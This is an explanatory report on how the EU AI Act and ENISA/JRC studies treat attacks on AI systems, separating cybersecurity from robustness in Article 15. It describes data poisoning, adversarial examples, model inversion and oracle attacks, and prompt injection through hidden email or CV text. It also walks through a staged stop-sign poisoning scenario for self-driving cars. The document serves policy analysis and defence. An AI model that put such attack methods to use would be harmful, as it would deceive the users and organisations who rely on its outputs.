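# Cyberattacks on AI systems and the robustness requirements of EU law

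## Background: AI systems, attacks and the structure of the AI Act

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it give wrong answers, reveal information it should keep private, or stop working. Attackers can target the system's ordinary software or the part that a developer has trained from data. The trained part has openings that ordinary software lacks: the training data, ready-made models from other suppliers, the inputs the finished system receives and the answers it returns. The main EU law on such attacks is the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, which obliges the makers of certain sensitive AI products to protect them. In July 2026 the EU's legislators postponed this obligation to December 2027 for some products and August 2028 for others.

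### Training a model and building a system around it

A program might, for example, sort photographs of moles into "benign" and "suspicious". The computer represents each photograph as a list of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in total. The model is a mathematical function, f(x; θ), which takes the list x and returns a score between 0 and 1. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the function, and there are often many millions of them. The parameters start out random, so the scores are worthless at first.

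To train the model, the developer collects photographs x₁ to xₙ and a doctor's label yᵢ for each, 1 for suspicious and 0 for benign. A training program runs some of the photographs through the function and measures how far each score is from its label (the "loss", L). It then calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss, and moves them all a little. After many thousands of rounds, it finds parameters θ that make the average of L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over all n photographs small.

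Nobody in this process writes down what a dangerous mole looks like. The rule the model learns is spread across its parameters, where the developer usually cannot read it. In an ordinary program, a programmer can often trace a flaw to a particular line and rewrite it. A flaw in θ cannot be traced to one place in this way, so the usual remedy is more training, which may change other behaviour too.

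Most developers then freeze the parameters and use the model to score new photographs. The large language models behind chatbots work on the same principle at a far greater scale. They first learn to predict the next piece of a text, and further training shapes how they answer.

On its own, the model is a file of numbers and a description of how to combine them. To use it, a clinic also needs a camera, code that crops and resizes the picture, a cut-off score above which a warning appears, a patient database and user accounts. The model and these other parts make up the AI system. Recital 97 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes the same distinction, stating that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface. By that reasoning, the European Commission treats a typical AI agent, a program that uses a model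 to carry out tasks, as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface.

The boundary between an AI model and an AI system is blurred. The Act's 68 definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, include "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" on its own. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces most definitions in standards and regulation back to the OECD and concludes that the blurred boundary makes it hard to settle who owes which obligation. It proposes defining the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and the system as the model plus everything added to it, including the interface. The distinction matters for security. A chatbot may refuse dangerous requests partly because of its training and partly because a separate filter screens the text. If an attacker gets through, the weakness may lie in the model or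 the filter, which different companies may have supplied.

### What an attacker can damage

Security specialists sort damage by three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can obtain it. Suppose someone submits a patient's photographs to the mole classifier, notices that the confidence scores are unusually high, and concludes that the developer trained the model on those pictures. That person may then be able to infer, without breaking into a database, that the patient once attended a skin-cancer clinic.

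Integrity means that data and results stay correct and free of unauthorised changes. An attacker could violate it by adding photographs of melanomas labelled "benign" to a public image collection that a developer uses to train a model. The model would then learn to classify some melanomas as benign, although the attacker never breached a server or stole a password.

Availability means the system works when its users need it. Attackers can flood any online service with requests. They can also send a language model requests that provoke extremely long answers. Each such request uses far more computing time than a normal question, so other users have to wait.

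A single attack can damage more than one of these. For example, text hidden in an email might induce an AI assistant to forward private files to a stranger. This would compromise the assistant's behaviour and, as a result, the confidentiality of the files.

This report is mostly about attacks *on* AI systems, which policy texts often group with two other subjects under the heading "AI and cybersecurity". One is attacks carried out *with* AI, as when criminals use a language model to write fraudulent emails or to search other people's software for flaws. The target of such an attack may contain no AI. The other is the use of AI to defend ordinary computers, as when a bank trains a model to pick out suspicious logins. The subjects overlap, since an attacker can mislead the bank's login detector, which is also an AI system, or hijack an agent and use it for the next break-in. But they call for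 different rules, because making the mole classifier hard to fool does nothing to stop anyone from using a chatbot to write malware. Attacks carried out with AI are covered later, alongside the most capable models and the EU's measures of 2026.

### Accident and attack in the same classifier

The clinic buys a new camera that takes sharper pictures with warmer colours than those in the training data. The classifier starts to make more mistakes, which nobody intended. The developer can measure the problem by collecting a few hundred photographs from the new camera and counting the errors, and can often fix it by correcting the colours or adding such photographs to the training data. If the model gets 8 photographs in 100 wrong, the clinic can expect about 8 errors in the next 100, as long as the camera and the patients stay much the same.

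Now suppose a dishonest clinic bills an insurer for removing harmless moles, and the insurer pays only when the classifier returns "suspicious". An employee changes a few pixel values in a photograph, keeps the changes that raise the score, and repeats this until the score passes the cut-off. The photograph may look the same to a dermatologist. The insurer can no longer rely on the error rate of 8 in 100, because the clinic submits only pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

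The camera problem concerns the average loss over the photographs the clinic is likely to take. The fraud concerns the largest loss the clinic can cause with a change δ small enough to escape notice. In the notation above, this is the maximum of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) over all such changes. A model with a low average loss can still have a very high maximum loss. Unlike a camera, the employee can also respond when the developer retrains the model, by searching again for a change that works.

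Article 15 of the AI Act covers the camera problem under robustness and the altered photograph under cybersecurity, in separate paragraphs. Recital 37 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, also lists "poor robustness or accuracy" and "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" as separate AI risks. The distinction depends on intention, which may not be visible in the picture itself. If a phone's photo filter happened to make the same pixel changes, the same technical failure would fall under robustness instead of cybersecurity.

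### How the AI Act is built

An EU regulation opens with recitals, which give the legislators' reasons, followed by articles and usually annexes. The articles and annexes are binding. Courts use the recitals to interpret them, but recitals create no duties of their own. Recitals matter for AI security because the 68 definitions in Article 3 of the AI Act cover neither "robustness" nor "cybersecurity", so readers have to work out what both terms mean from Article 15 and the related recitals.

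The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page. The highest level covers nine practices that the law bans, and the lowest covers the majority of systems, which pose little or no risk. The cybersecurity duty in Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, the level just below the bans. The Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk.

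One way an AI system can be high-risk is through Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws. The system must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must also require assessment by an outside body. The mole classifier would be high-risk on this basis if medical-device law required such an assessment. The 2026 amendment narrowed what counts as a safety component. According to recital 7 of the amending law, a system that serves only convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation does not perform a safety function. The amendment also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The AI Act mostly does not apply directly to Section B products, so the matching requirements have to come through the product's own law. The Commission must now write them into the Machinery Regulation so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

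A system can also be classed as high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The European Commission gives exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but the provider must document that judgment and register the system. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

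A spam filter or a shop's chatbot will normally fall outside both routes, and so outside Article 15. The Act classifies systems by the harm they could do in their particular use, not by how easy they are to attack.

The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, with duties that apply to the model itself. These models can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The language models behind chatbots are an example. The most capable models, those with "systemic risk", are subject to further duties, including security duties. A company that builds a high-risk product on someone else's general-purpose model still has to meet the high-risk requirements for the whole system.

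A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A hospital that buys the mole classifier is a deployer, while one that commissions a classifier and runs it under its own name is a provider, with most of the duties that follow.

What those duties require in practice depends heavily on technical standards. The European Ombudsman notes that since 1985, EU product legislation has set "essential requirements" and left the detail to harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write these standards. It made a formal request for the AI Act in May 2023, which CEN and CENELEC accepted, and their joint committee JTC 21 does the drafting. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the subject lists ten areas, with robustness and cybersecurity as separate entries.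 The JRC, the Commission's in-house research service, points out in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that because AI is software, some cybersecurity controls in existing information-security standards will also apply to it.

A provider who follows a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity. Once the Official Journal, the EU's law gazette, has published a reference to the standard, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the law unless they can prove otherwise. Under the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* page, the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the requirement in question. A standard that covered stolen passwords but not altered photographs would create no presumption about a system's defences against altered photographs.

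### When the duties apply

The JRC reported in 2024 that drafting of the standards was slower than the participants had expected. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the AI Act to postpone the high-risk rules. In recital 40, the legislators attribute the postponement to delays in the standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national supervisory authorities. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. With its changes, the main dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* are as follows.

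| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first prohibitions apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules apply; enforcement begins, including for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to Annex I products |

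Article 1, point 40, of the amending regulation sets the two high-risk dates by rewriting Article 113 of the AI Act. The law firm Cooley puts the delay at 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I. Recital 1 of the amending regulation still describes the old timetable, under which all rules apply by 2 August 2027, but the article prevails over the recital.

In December 2026 no provider of a high-risk system is yet bound by Article 15, though other security law may already cover the same product. Even after the relevant date, a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before then can go on selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the provider does not significantly change the design. Recital 39, which explains this exemption, does not mention the discovery of a new way to attack the system as something that would end it.

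Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This deadline appears in the paragraph on systems already on the market, so it reads more naturally as the end date for their exemption. On that reading, a welfare office that buys a newly launched high-risk system in 2028 gets no extra time. Cooley, however, presents the date as a special late deadline for every system intended for public authorities.

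## How EU policy separated cybersecurity from robustness, 2019 to 2024

Article 15 of the AI Act deals with accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. In their 2019 and 2020 texts on AI, the European Commission and its advisers treated resistance to attack as one part of robustness. The Commission moved attacks to cybersecurity in its 2021 draft of the Act, and the European Parliament lengthened the list of attacks in 2023.

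### Attacks as part of robustness, 2019 and 2020

In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent advisory body, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which presented its Ethics Guidelines on 8 April 2019. According to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page, the group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. The Guidelines were voluntary and contained seven requirements, the second of which was "technical robustness and safety".

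The experts tied this requirement to the prevention of harm, which helps explain why it covers both attacks and accidents. A missed melanoma harms the patient just as much whether a new camera or a forged picture caused the error. Under "resilience to attack and security", one of the requirement's four parts, the experts listed poisoned training data, model leaks, and attacks on the underlying hardware and software. Even this part covered some accidents, because the experts added that unexpected situations, as well as malice, can corrupt data and systems.

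The group then tried out a set of questions for developers in the second half of 2019, interviewed fifty companies about it, and published the revised version in July 2020 as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). Its section on technical robustness opens with security, and the first question there covers design faults, outages, attacks and misuse all at once. Later questions are more specific. Developers should say whether they considered three attacks:

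- data poisoning, or manipulating the training data;
- model evasion, or designing an input that the model will classify wrongly;
- model inversion, or working backwards from a model to information it should not reveal.

They should also say whether they had hired or appointed people to test the system by attacking it, whether it had a cybersecurity certificate, and how long they would supply security updates.

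The list describes model inversion inconsistently, as inferring the model's parameters in the question and as inferring the training data in the glossary. Inferring the parameters mainly harms the company that paid for the training, while inferring the data can expose a patient's medical history. The AI Act later used the broader term "confidentiality attacks", which can cover both.

None of this was binding. Developers assessed themselves, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI did not guarantee that a system assessed with the list would meet the seven requirements.

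The Commission had meanwhile begun to plan binding rules. Its White Paper of February 2020 proposed six types of requirement for high-risk AI, and cybersecurity was not one of them. The paper covered attacks under "robustness and accuracy", after accuracy, reproducible results and the handling of errors. The Commission wanted systems to withstand both overt attacks and "more subtle attempts to manipulate data or algorithms themselves". The paper mentioned the EU's Cybersecurity Act only in a footnote, as one possible basis for procedures for checking systems before sale.

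### The 2021 proposal

Only the European Commission can formally propose most EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each adopt a position on the proposal and then negotiate a common text. This process began for the AI Act on 21 April 2021 with the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021).

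Article 15 of the proposal already had its present title, "Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". Paragraph 3 required resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 4 required resilience to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use or performance. Attacks first came under cybersecurity in this paragraph. Where appropriate, providers would have to take measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the model err) and "model flaws".

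The proposal's list named no attack that extracts information, although the experts' Guidelines had mentioned leaks of the model and their self-assessment list had mentioned model inversion. The opening sentence of paragraph 4 may explain the omission, since it concerned attempts to alter a system's use or performance, and someone can copy a model or reconstruct its training data without altering either.

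The proposal's recitals also separated cybersecurity from robustness less clearly than its articles did. Recital 51 described data poisoning and adversarial attacks as matters of cybersecurity, in line with paragraph 4. But recital 50 still defined technical robustness as resilience to the system's own limitations and to "malicious actions", so under the recitals alone the same attack would fall under both headings.

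The European Commission chose to regulate even though providers already have a commercial reason to resist attacks, since customers may abandon a product that is easy to fool. It based this choice on its *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal. According to the memorandum at the front of the proposal, the Commission compared options ranging from a voluntary label to binding rules for every AI system, and settled on binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes for the rest. It acknowledged that many diligent companies already met the requirements, which it had derived from the 2019 Guidelines after more than 350 organisations had tried the Guidelines out.

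The Commission proposed a law partly because some member states were considering their own rules. Different national rules would have split the EU market and left companies unsure what they had to do. The Commission also pointed to the opacity and complexity of AI systems and their dependence on data, which can put people's fundamental rights at risk. Opacity also weakens the commercial incentive to make systems robust, because a hospital comparing two mole classifiers cannot easily see which is harder to fool, and so may not pay more for it.

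Attacks on AI systems sometimes harm someone other than the customer. When an employer buys a CV-sorting program, for example, an applicant can lose a job because a rival manipulated the program. The provider and the employer may never find out.

The expected cost of compliance was modest. The European Commission estimated that meeting all the high-risk requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system priced at €170,000, or roughly 4% of the price, and that verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. These were forecasts for 2025, made before anyone had written the technical standards, so they are weak evidence of what resistance to attack costs in practice. The extra cost would be lower for companies that already had good security, and the law would mainly affect their less careful competitors.

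### How the list of attacks grew

The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and left the Commission's list of attacks unchanged. Its negotiators had given more attention to the robustness paragraph. In January 2022 they reworked the rule on feedback loops, which can arise without an attacker when a system keeps learning after it is sold and its own biased outputs influence the data it learns from next.

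The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), by the Bulgarian member Eva Maydell, pointed out that developers had no relevant European metrics. She proposed a common European benchmarking authority to show developers how to meet the standards and measure the results. A weaker version became law, requiring the Commission to encourage benchmarks. This provision names accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, so benchmarks for resistance to attack are covered only by the phrase "any other relevant performance metrics". Under the White Paper's scheme, they would have counted as robustness benchmarks.

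The full Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Union's record of the procedure. The amendments (European Parliament, 2023) added manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training" to the list of attacks, under the name model poisoning, and gave "model evasion" as another name for adversarial examples. They also added confidentiality attacks, restoring a subject that the Commission had left out in 2021.

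Both additions covered known threats. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been publishing reports on threats to AI since 2020. But by 2023 many more companies were building products on models trained by someone else, which made it harder to justify a list that covered only the training data.

The 2021 text required providers to take measures to "prevent and control for" these attacks. Parliament also added measures to detect, respond to and resolve them, so the duty would continue after an attack had succeeded.

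The negotiators accepted most of this. Algolia's *Article 15*, a copy of the article from shortly before its final renumbering, contains Parliament's longer list and all five verbs. It omits Parliament's closing phrase about attacks "which could lead to harmful decision-making". That phrase could have excluded some data thefts, since stealing a patient record may not change any later diagnosis. The negotiators also dropped Parliament's demand that providers follow "security by design and by default". When they gave the new paragraph on benchmarks its own number, the paragraph on attacks moved from 15(4) to 15(5).

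| Text | Where attacks appear | Attacks named |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics Guidelines, 2019 | Technical robustness and safety | Data poisoning, model leakage, attacks on infrastructure |
| White Paper, February 2020 | Robustness and accuracy | Overt attacks, subtler manipulation of data or algorithms |
| High-Level Expert Group on AI's self-assessment list, July 2020 | Technical robustness and safety | Data poisoning, model evasion, model inversion |
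| European Commission's proposal, 2021 | Cybersecurity | Data poisoning, adversarial examples, model flaws |
| Council position, 2022 | Cybersecurity | As in 2021 |
| European Parliament's position, 2023 | Cybersecurity | As in 2021, plus model poisoning and confidentiality attacks |
| AI Act, 2024 | Cybersecurity | As in Parliament's position |

### What remains of the old scheme

The final recitals match the articles better than the 2021 recitals did. Recital 75, on technical robustness, no longer mentions malicious actions and covers only harmful behaviour that results from limitations of the system or its environment. Recital 76, on cybersecurity, covers attacks by malicious third parties.

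Recital 27 is an exception to this division. It restates the seven principles of the 2019 Guidelines, and under "technical robustness and safety" it includes resilience against attempts to alter a system so that third parties can use it unlawfully. The wording comes from an article of general principles that Parliament wanted to apply to all AI systems. The negotiators dropped the article and put the principles in a recital, where they create no duties.

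The inconsistency should do little harm for high-risk systems, because Recital 27 describes the Guidelines and a court would have no reason to prefer it to the wording of Article 15. It matters more for other systems, because the legislators wanted the seven principles to be a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. A company that signs such a code for a shop's chatbot may find attacks listed under robustness, although Article 15 uses cybersecurity for attacks on high-risk systems.

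Machine-learning researchers add to the confusion by using "robustness" for both subjects. Non-adversarial robustness is a model's ability to cope with a new camera or a noisy recording, and adversarial robustness is its ability to cope with an input chosen by an attacker. Article 15(4) of the Act, on robustness, corresponds to the non-adversarial kind, and Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, corresponds to the adversarial kind. An engineer looking for the Act's provisions on adversarial examples will therefore find them under cybersecurity.

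Cybersecurity under the Act includes some attacks that researchers would not call tests of a model's adversarial robustness. For example, someone who steals an administrator's password and swaps the model for another one has attacked the system in the sense of Article 15(5). Copying a model by collecting its answers is also a cybersecurity matter under the Act, although the model may answer every question correctly.

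### A different definition in the Cybersecurity Act

EU law already defined cybersecurity when the Commission drafted the AI Act. The Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881, gave ENISA a permanent mandate and created a framework for security certificates. It defines cybersecurity as the activities necessary to protect network and information systems, their users and other affected people from cyber threats. A cyber threat is "any potential circumstance, event or action" capable of harming those people or of damaging the systems or interrupting their work.

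The 2019 definition of a cyber threat includes circumstances and events, so it does not require an attacker. It covers a flood that destroys a hospital's servers, or a faulty script that scrambles the labels on its training images. The certification rules in the same law support this broad reading, because their objectives include protecting data against accidental as well as unauthorised loss or alteration. Article 15(5) of the AI Act, by contrast, concerns attempts by third parties. The flood and the script would fall under robustness or the separate rules on data quality.

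The AI Act does not define cybersecurity in a way that settles how broadly Article 15 uses the word. Paragraph 5 may describe everything the article means by it, or the word may have its 2019 meaning in the general duty of paragraph 1, with paragraph 5 spelling out only the part that concerns attackers.

The narrow reading seems better, because the wide reading would make cybersecurity overlap with much of paragraph 4, and recital 76 refers throughout to malicious third parties. The wide reading has some support, though, because lawmakers normally try to use a technical term consistently across EU laws. The difference could matter in practice, since the AI Act lets some certificates issued under the Cybersecurity Act count as evidence of compliance with Article 15. Such a certificate might cover floods in detail but barely address adversarial examples.

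### Whether the division makes sense

The case for separate duties begins with the different causes of accidents and attacks. Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly (2022), in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity*, define safety as freedom from accidents or losses and cybersecurity as freedom from adversarial failures. They note that people who work in cybersecurity assume no defence will ever be perfect. If that is right, a successful attack does not by itself prove that the provider was careless, and no provider could comply with a law that required complete resistance to attack. A more sensible test is whether the provider's defences were appropriate to the risk.

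A provider also has different degrees of control over the two problems. It can test common cameras before the sale, but it cannot control how much time and money a fraudster will spend. The Commission had argued in the White Paper that each obligation should fall on whoever is best placed to address the risk, and that developers have less control once a system is in use. The difference in control is only partial, though, because a provider also cannot control which camera a clinic buys in five years' time, and it can control some defences against attack, such as checking where its training data came from.

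A provider can publish its system's error rate for blurred photographs without weakening the system, but publishing the exact pixel changes that turn "benign" into "suspicious" shows fraudsters how to carry out the same attack.

One argument against separating cybersecurity from robustness is that the same weakness can cause a failure by accident or through an attack. Suppose a CV-sorting program reads all the text in a file, including white text on a white background. One applicant has reused an old template without knowing that it contains a hidden list of someone else's qualifications. Another has typed in such a list on purpose. The program overrates both applicants, and making it read only what a person would see on the page fixes both errors. As with the phone filter and the altered mole photograph, only intention separates a robustness problem from a cybersecurity problem here.

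The Act's cybersecurity paragraph has listed "model flaws" since 2021, although these can exist without an attacker, and the legislators never moved the term to the robustness paragraph. Ludvigsen and colleagues report a view that safety increasingly covers cybersecurity, citing EU guidance on medical devices. Not every successful attack causes an accident, but an attack on a device that treats patients can.

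For high-risk systems the objections do not seem decisive, because the same provider has both duties for the same product. If the CV program's flaw is not a cybersecurity failure, it is probably a robustness failure that the provider must still deal with. The greater danger is how companies and standards bodies divide the work. A robustness team might test only for accidents and a security team only for break-ins, so neither would test for white text in a CV.

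The division matters more for the most capable general-purpose models, because Article 55 imposes a cybersecurity duty on their providers but no matching general duty of robustness. Whether a failure of one of these models counts as an attack can therefore decide which obligation applies, or whether any specific obligation applies.

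## Which threats to AI systems EU bodies emphasised

ENISA published its first list of threats to AI in December 2020, four months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The list contained every kind of attack that Article 15 of the Act now names. Over the next three years, ENISA and the JRC, the Commission's research service, wrote a shorter list, a set of attack scenarios and advice on standards. Their early work mostly concerned models that classify images or make predictions. It left out prompt injection, in which text that a language model reads contains instructions that divert it from its task. National agencies began addressing that threat in 2023.

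### How ENISA drew up its lists

*AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (ENISA, 2020) first lists what a developer has to protect and then examines how each item could fail, as ENISA does in its annual reports on ordinary cyber threats. It divides the life of an AI system into twelve stages, from defining the business goal, through collecting data and training the model, to maintaining the finished product and judging whether it was worth the money.

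One of these stages is transfer learning, in which a developer further trains a model that someone else has already trained. ENISA acknowledged that this is usually part of training, but made it a separate stage. The separation is useful for security because a developer who builds a mole classifier from another company's model also inherits anything an attacker has hidden in that model.

ENISA sorted the things to protect at each stage into six classes:

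- data;
- models;
- actors, such as developers, data suppliers and users;
- processes, such as labelling and training;
- environment and tools, such as cloud services and software libraries;
- artefacts, such as access lists and model designs.

It then asked how a failure of each item would affect confidentiality, integrity and availability. This produced a list of 74 threats in eight categories. Three categories involve an attacker by definition: malicious abuse, interception and physical attack. The others are unintentional damage, malfunctions, outages, disasters and legal action. Some threats appear in more than one category. For example, wrong labels on training data come under both malicious abuse and unintentional damage.

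The list therefore fits the broad meaning of cybersecurity in the 2019 Cybersecurity Act better than the narrower one in Article 15(5) of the AI Act. ENISA also counted robustness, safety and transparency among the properties that an attack can damage.

The fifth step of ENISA's method was to identify a particular system's weaknesses, but the agency left most of this for later because those weaknesses depend on how people use the system. It did not rank the possible attackers by likelihood. It said little about cloud services, networks and sensors, and referred readers to its other reports. A hospital could use the list to check whether it had overlooked something, but not to decide what to fix first.

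In a footnote, ENISA assumed that data sources were already secure, yet the list of threats includes attackers who compromise data suppliers or insert false records into a training set. A developer who relied on the footnote would skip some of the checks that the list calls for.

A year later the agency produced a much shorter list for development teams. For ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), the authors started from the 2020 threats, reviewed more than 200 documents, about a hundred of them on security, and consulted ENISA's working group of outside experts. They settled on six main threats:

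- evasion;
- oracle attacks, in which someone sends many inputs and learns about the model or its training data from the answers;
- poisoning of the data or the model;
- disclosure of the model or data, for instance through careless handling;
- compromise of a software component or development tool;
- failure or malfunction, including human error.

Oracle attacks and disclosure can have the same result. A thief might reconstruct a patient's record by querying the mole classifier thousands of times, or copy it from an unprotected test server. ENISA noted that oracle attacks could count as a kind of disclosure but listed them separately. Separating them makes sense in practice, since a password on the test server would not stop a thief from querying the classifier.

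The 2021 study also proposed 37 security measures. Some were ordinary, such as access controls, and others were specific to machine learning, such as adding adversarial examples to the training data. ENISA acknowledged that some protections reduced performance. It also acknowledged that nobody had tested the machine-learning measures in depth or standardised how to apply them, so developers could not tell how much protection they would gain by adopting all 37.

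### Suppliers and ordinary break-ins

In the summary of its 2020 report, ENISA singled out the supply chain as particularly significant. A company making a mole classifier might use a public collection of photographs, a model trained abroad, free software libraries and rented computers. ENISA described threats at each point, including hidden backdoors in ready-made models and malicious code in libraries. The agency wanted the EU to develop its own secure AI suppliers and hoped that "AI made in Europe" would become a seal of quality. This was partly industrial policy, and a supplier's location does not by itself show that anyone has checked its data.

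The Commission later described the priorities differently. *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity*, a page on its online platform Futurium, singles out the resilience of algorithms to adversarial inputs, data manipulation and poisoning as particularly significant. Both concerns are in the 2020 report, but someone who read only this page might think that ENISA was mainly worried about the algorithms.

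The two concerns combine in self-driving cars. Dede, Hamon and colleagues set out five hypothetical attacks in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a joint study that ENISA and the JRC published in February 2021. For each attack they estimated, among other things, the risk of a "cascade effect", in which the attack would spread beyond the first car.

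| Attack | Attacker's way in | Risk of spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Altered road signs or markings | Stickers, paint or projected light | Low |
| Interference with the car's planning of its movements | A flaw in the car's internet-connected control unit | High |
| Poisoned recognition of stop signs | Fake signs that end up in the manufacturer's training data | Medium |
| Malicious software update | A break-in at the manufacturer's server | High |
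| Jammed or false sensor signals | Radio interference | High |

The poisoning attack starts with a sign that has the shape and colour of a stop sign but reads "SHOP". A car stops in front of it as a precaution and reports it to the manufacturer as unusual. An employee sees that it is not a real traffic sign and labels the picture "do not stop". The attacker repeats this with several cars to make the example more likely to enter the next round of training. Once the manufacturer has sent the updated model to its cars, the attacker puts a sticker on a real stop sign, turning the T into an H, and the cars drive through.

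This does not require breaking into a computer, and the employee's label is correct. The manufacturer could still catch the attack by checking the cars' reports more carefully, for example by asking why so many cars have encountered the same strange sign.

The malicious update hardly involves machine learning. An attacker who controls the manufacturer's server can replace the model with one that does not recognise pedestrians and send it to every car of that make. Dede and colleagues listed sixteen countermeasures, all of them ordinary security measures, including strong passwords, audit logs and a check that updates are genuine. Altering a road sign, the attack that needs the most knowledge of machine learning, affects only the cars that drive past it.

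ENISA's 2021 study on algorithms similarly listed poor management of access rights as a weakness behind every main threat except evasion. A company that spent its whole security budget on making its model hard to fool would remain exposed to most of the other threats.

### How much of the evidence came from laboratories

In 2020 ENISA justified its work partly by pointing to "reported cases of malicious attacks". Its three references were an article on deepfakes, an article on graffiti that makes models misread road signs, and an academic paper on attacks against medical machine learning. The road-sign and medical examples came from research, and deepfakes are attacks carried out with AI, so none of the three is evidence of malicious attacks on AI systems.

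Dede and colleagues stated more explicitly that knowledge of AI security in self-driving cars was limited to theory and to experiments in laboratories and controlled environments. Some of these experiments used commercial products. In one, researchers stuck a strip of black tape on a 35-mile-an-hour sign, and a Tesla read it as 85. Another group projected a false traffic sign from a drone and fooled Mobileye, a widely used driver-assistance system.

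The study also demonstrates two attacks on a model that recognises traffic signs. In one, tiny changes to a picture containing two signs made the model report more than a hundred. In the other, a pattern resembling a sticker made it mistake "keep right" for "priority road".

The road tests are better evidence than calculations on stored pictures, because light, distance and the camera's processing can all make an altered image ineffective. But they show only that someone with enough skill and time can carry out the attack, not how often criminals try it or whether they would prefer to cut down the sign.

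The lists also reflect what researchers chose to study. ENISA wrote that classification, or sorting inputs into categories, had more known vulnerabilities than other kinds of learning because it was more popular. Dede and colleagues noted that research on adversarial attacks had developed around image classification and that their own study reflected this. Altered pictures may be prominent because a researcher can download a model and thousands of photographs and try an attack without breaking the law.

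The shortage of recorded incidents does not prove that attacks are rare. If a clinic alters a photograph to deceive an insurer, the picture looks normal and the insurer has no reason to investigate. Dede and colleagues warned that attacks on a car's sensors can go unnoticed, and ENISA counted a team's failure to report an incident as a threat in itself. There was also good reason to act before incidents occurred, since the first successful attack on a fleet of cars could kill people. The laboratory evidence was enough to justify some protection, but a company could not use it to decide how to divide its money between defending against poisoned data and defending against stolen passwords.

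### Whole systems and risk assessments

By 2023 the EU bodies were advising companies to work out which threats mattered for each product. JRC's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* sets out principles for complying with the Commission's draft of Article 15. The cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole, and the provider needs a security risk assessment to decide how to meet it.

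The provider has more options when it considers the whole system. Suppose no amount of training stops altered pixels from fooling the mole classifier. The insurer could still make the fraud much harder by accepting only photographs that come straight from a sealed camera, which a dishonest employee would have no chance to edit.

The JRC acknowledged that current methods for securing models have limits, but concluded that a system could still comply if measures elsewhere reduced the risk enough. It thought this might not be possible for some high-risk systems built on new kinds of AI. This implies that some products should stay off the market until better defences exist. For example, a chatbot that gives medical advice to anyone who types a question has no safeguard comparable to a sealed camera.

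ENISA's study *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023) also concludes that the right measures depend on the system. It says existing security standards can cover some of the risks because AI is in essence software, but companies need guidance on applying them to AI. The study found gaps in the standards for tracing where data and components come from and for measuring robustness. Some defences were still at the research stage and might not be mature enough for a full standard.

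Bezombes and colleagues also distinguished a narrow meaning of AI cybersecurity from a broad one. The narrow meaning is protection against attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The broad meaning adds qualities that make a system trustworthy, such as accuracy, human oversight and robustness. Under the broad meaning, robustness supports cybersecurity, whereas the 2019 Ethics Guidelines had treated resistance to attack as part of robustness.

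The broad sense is useful in practice because a doctor who reviews the classifier's results to catch ordinary mistakes may also be the first to notice an attack, and records of where each photograph came from help to find both careless and malicious labels. The paper mainly used the narrow sense, but it warned that the standards bodies might handle trustworthiness separately in their AI work and their security work. At CEN and CENELEC, one committee was working on cybersecurity in the narrow sense and another, JTC 21, on AI in the broad sense.

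In June 2023 ENISA arranged its advice in three layers: general cybersecurity, measures specific to AI, and measures for particular sectors. A hospital would start with passwords and backups, then address poisoning and adversarial examples, and finally the risks specific to medicine. This order makes sense because the best-tested measures come first.

### Language models and agents

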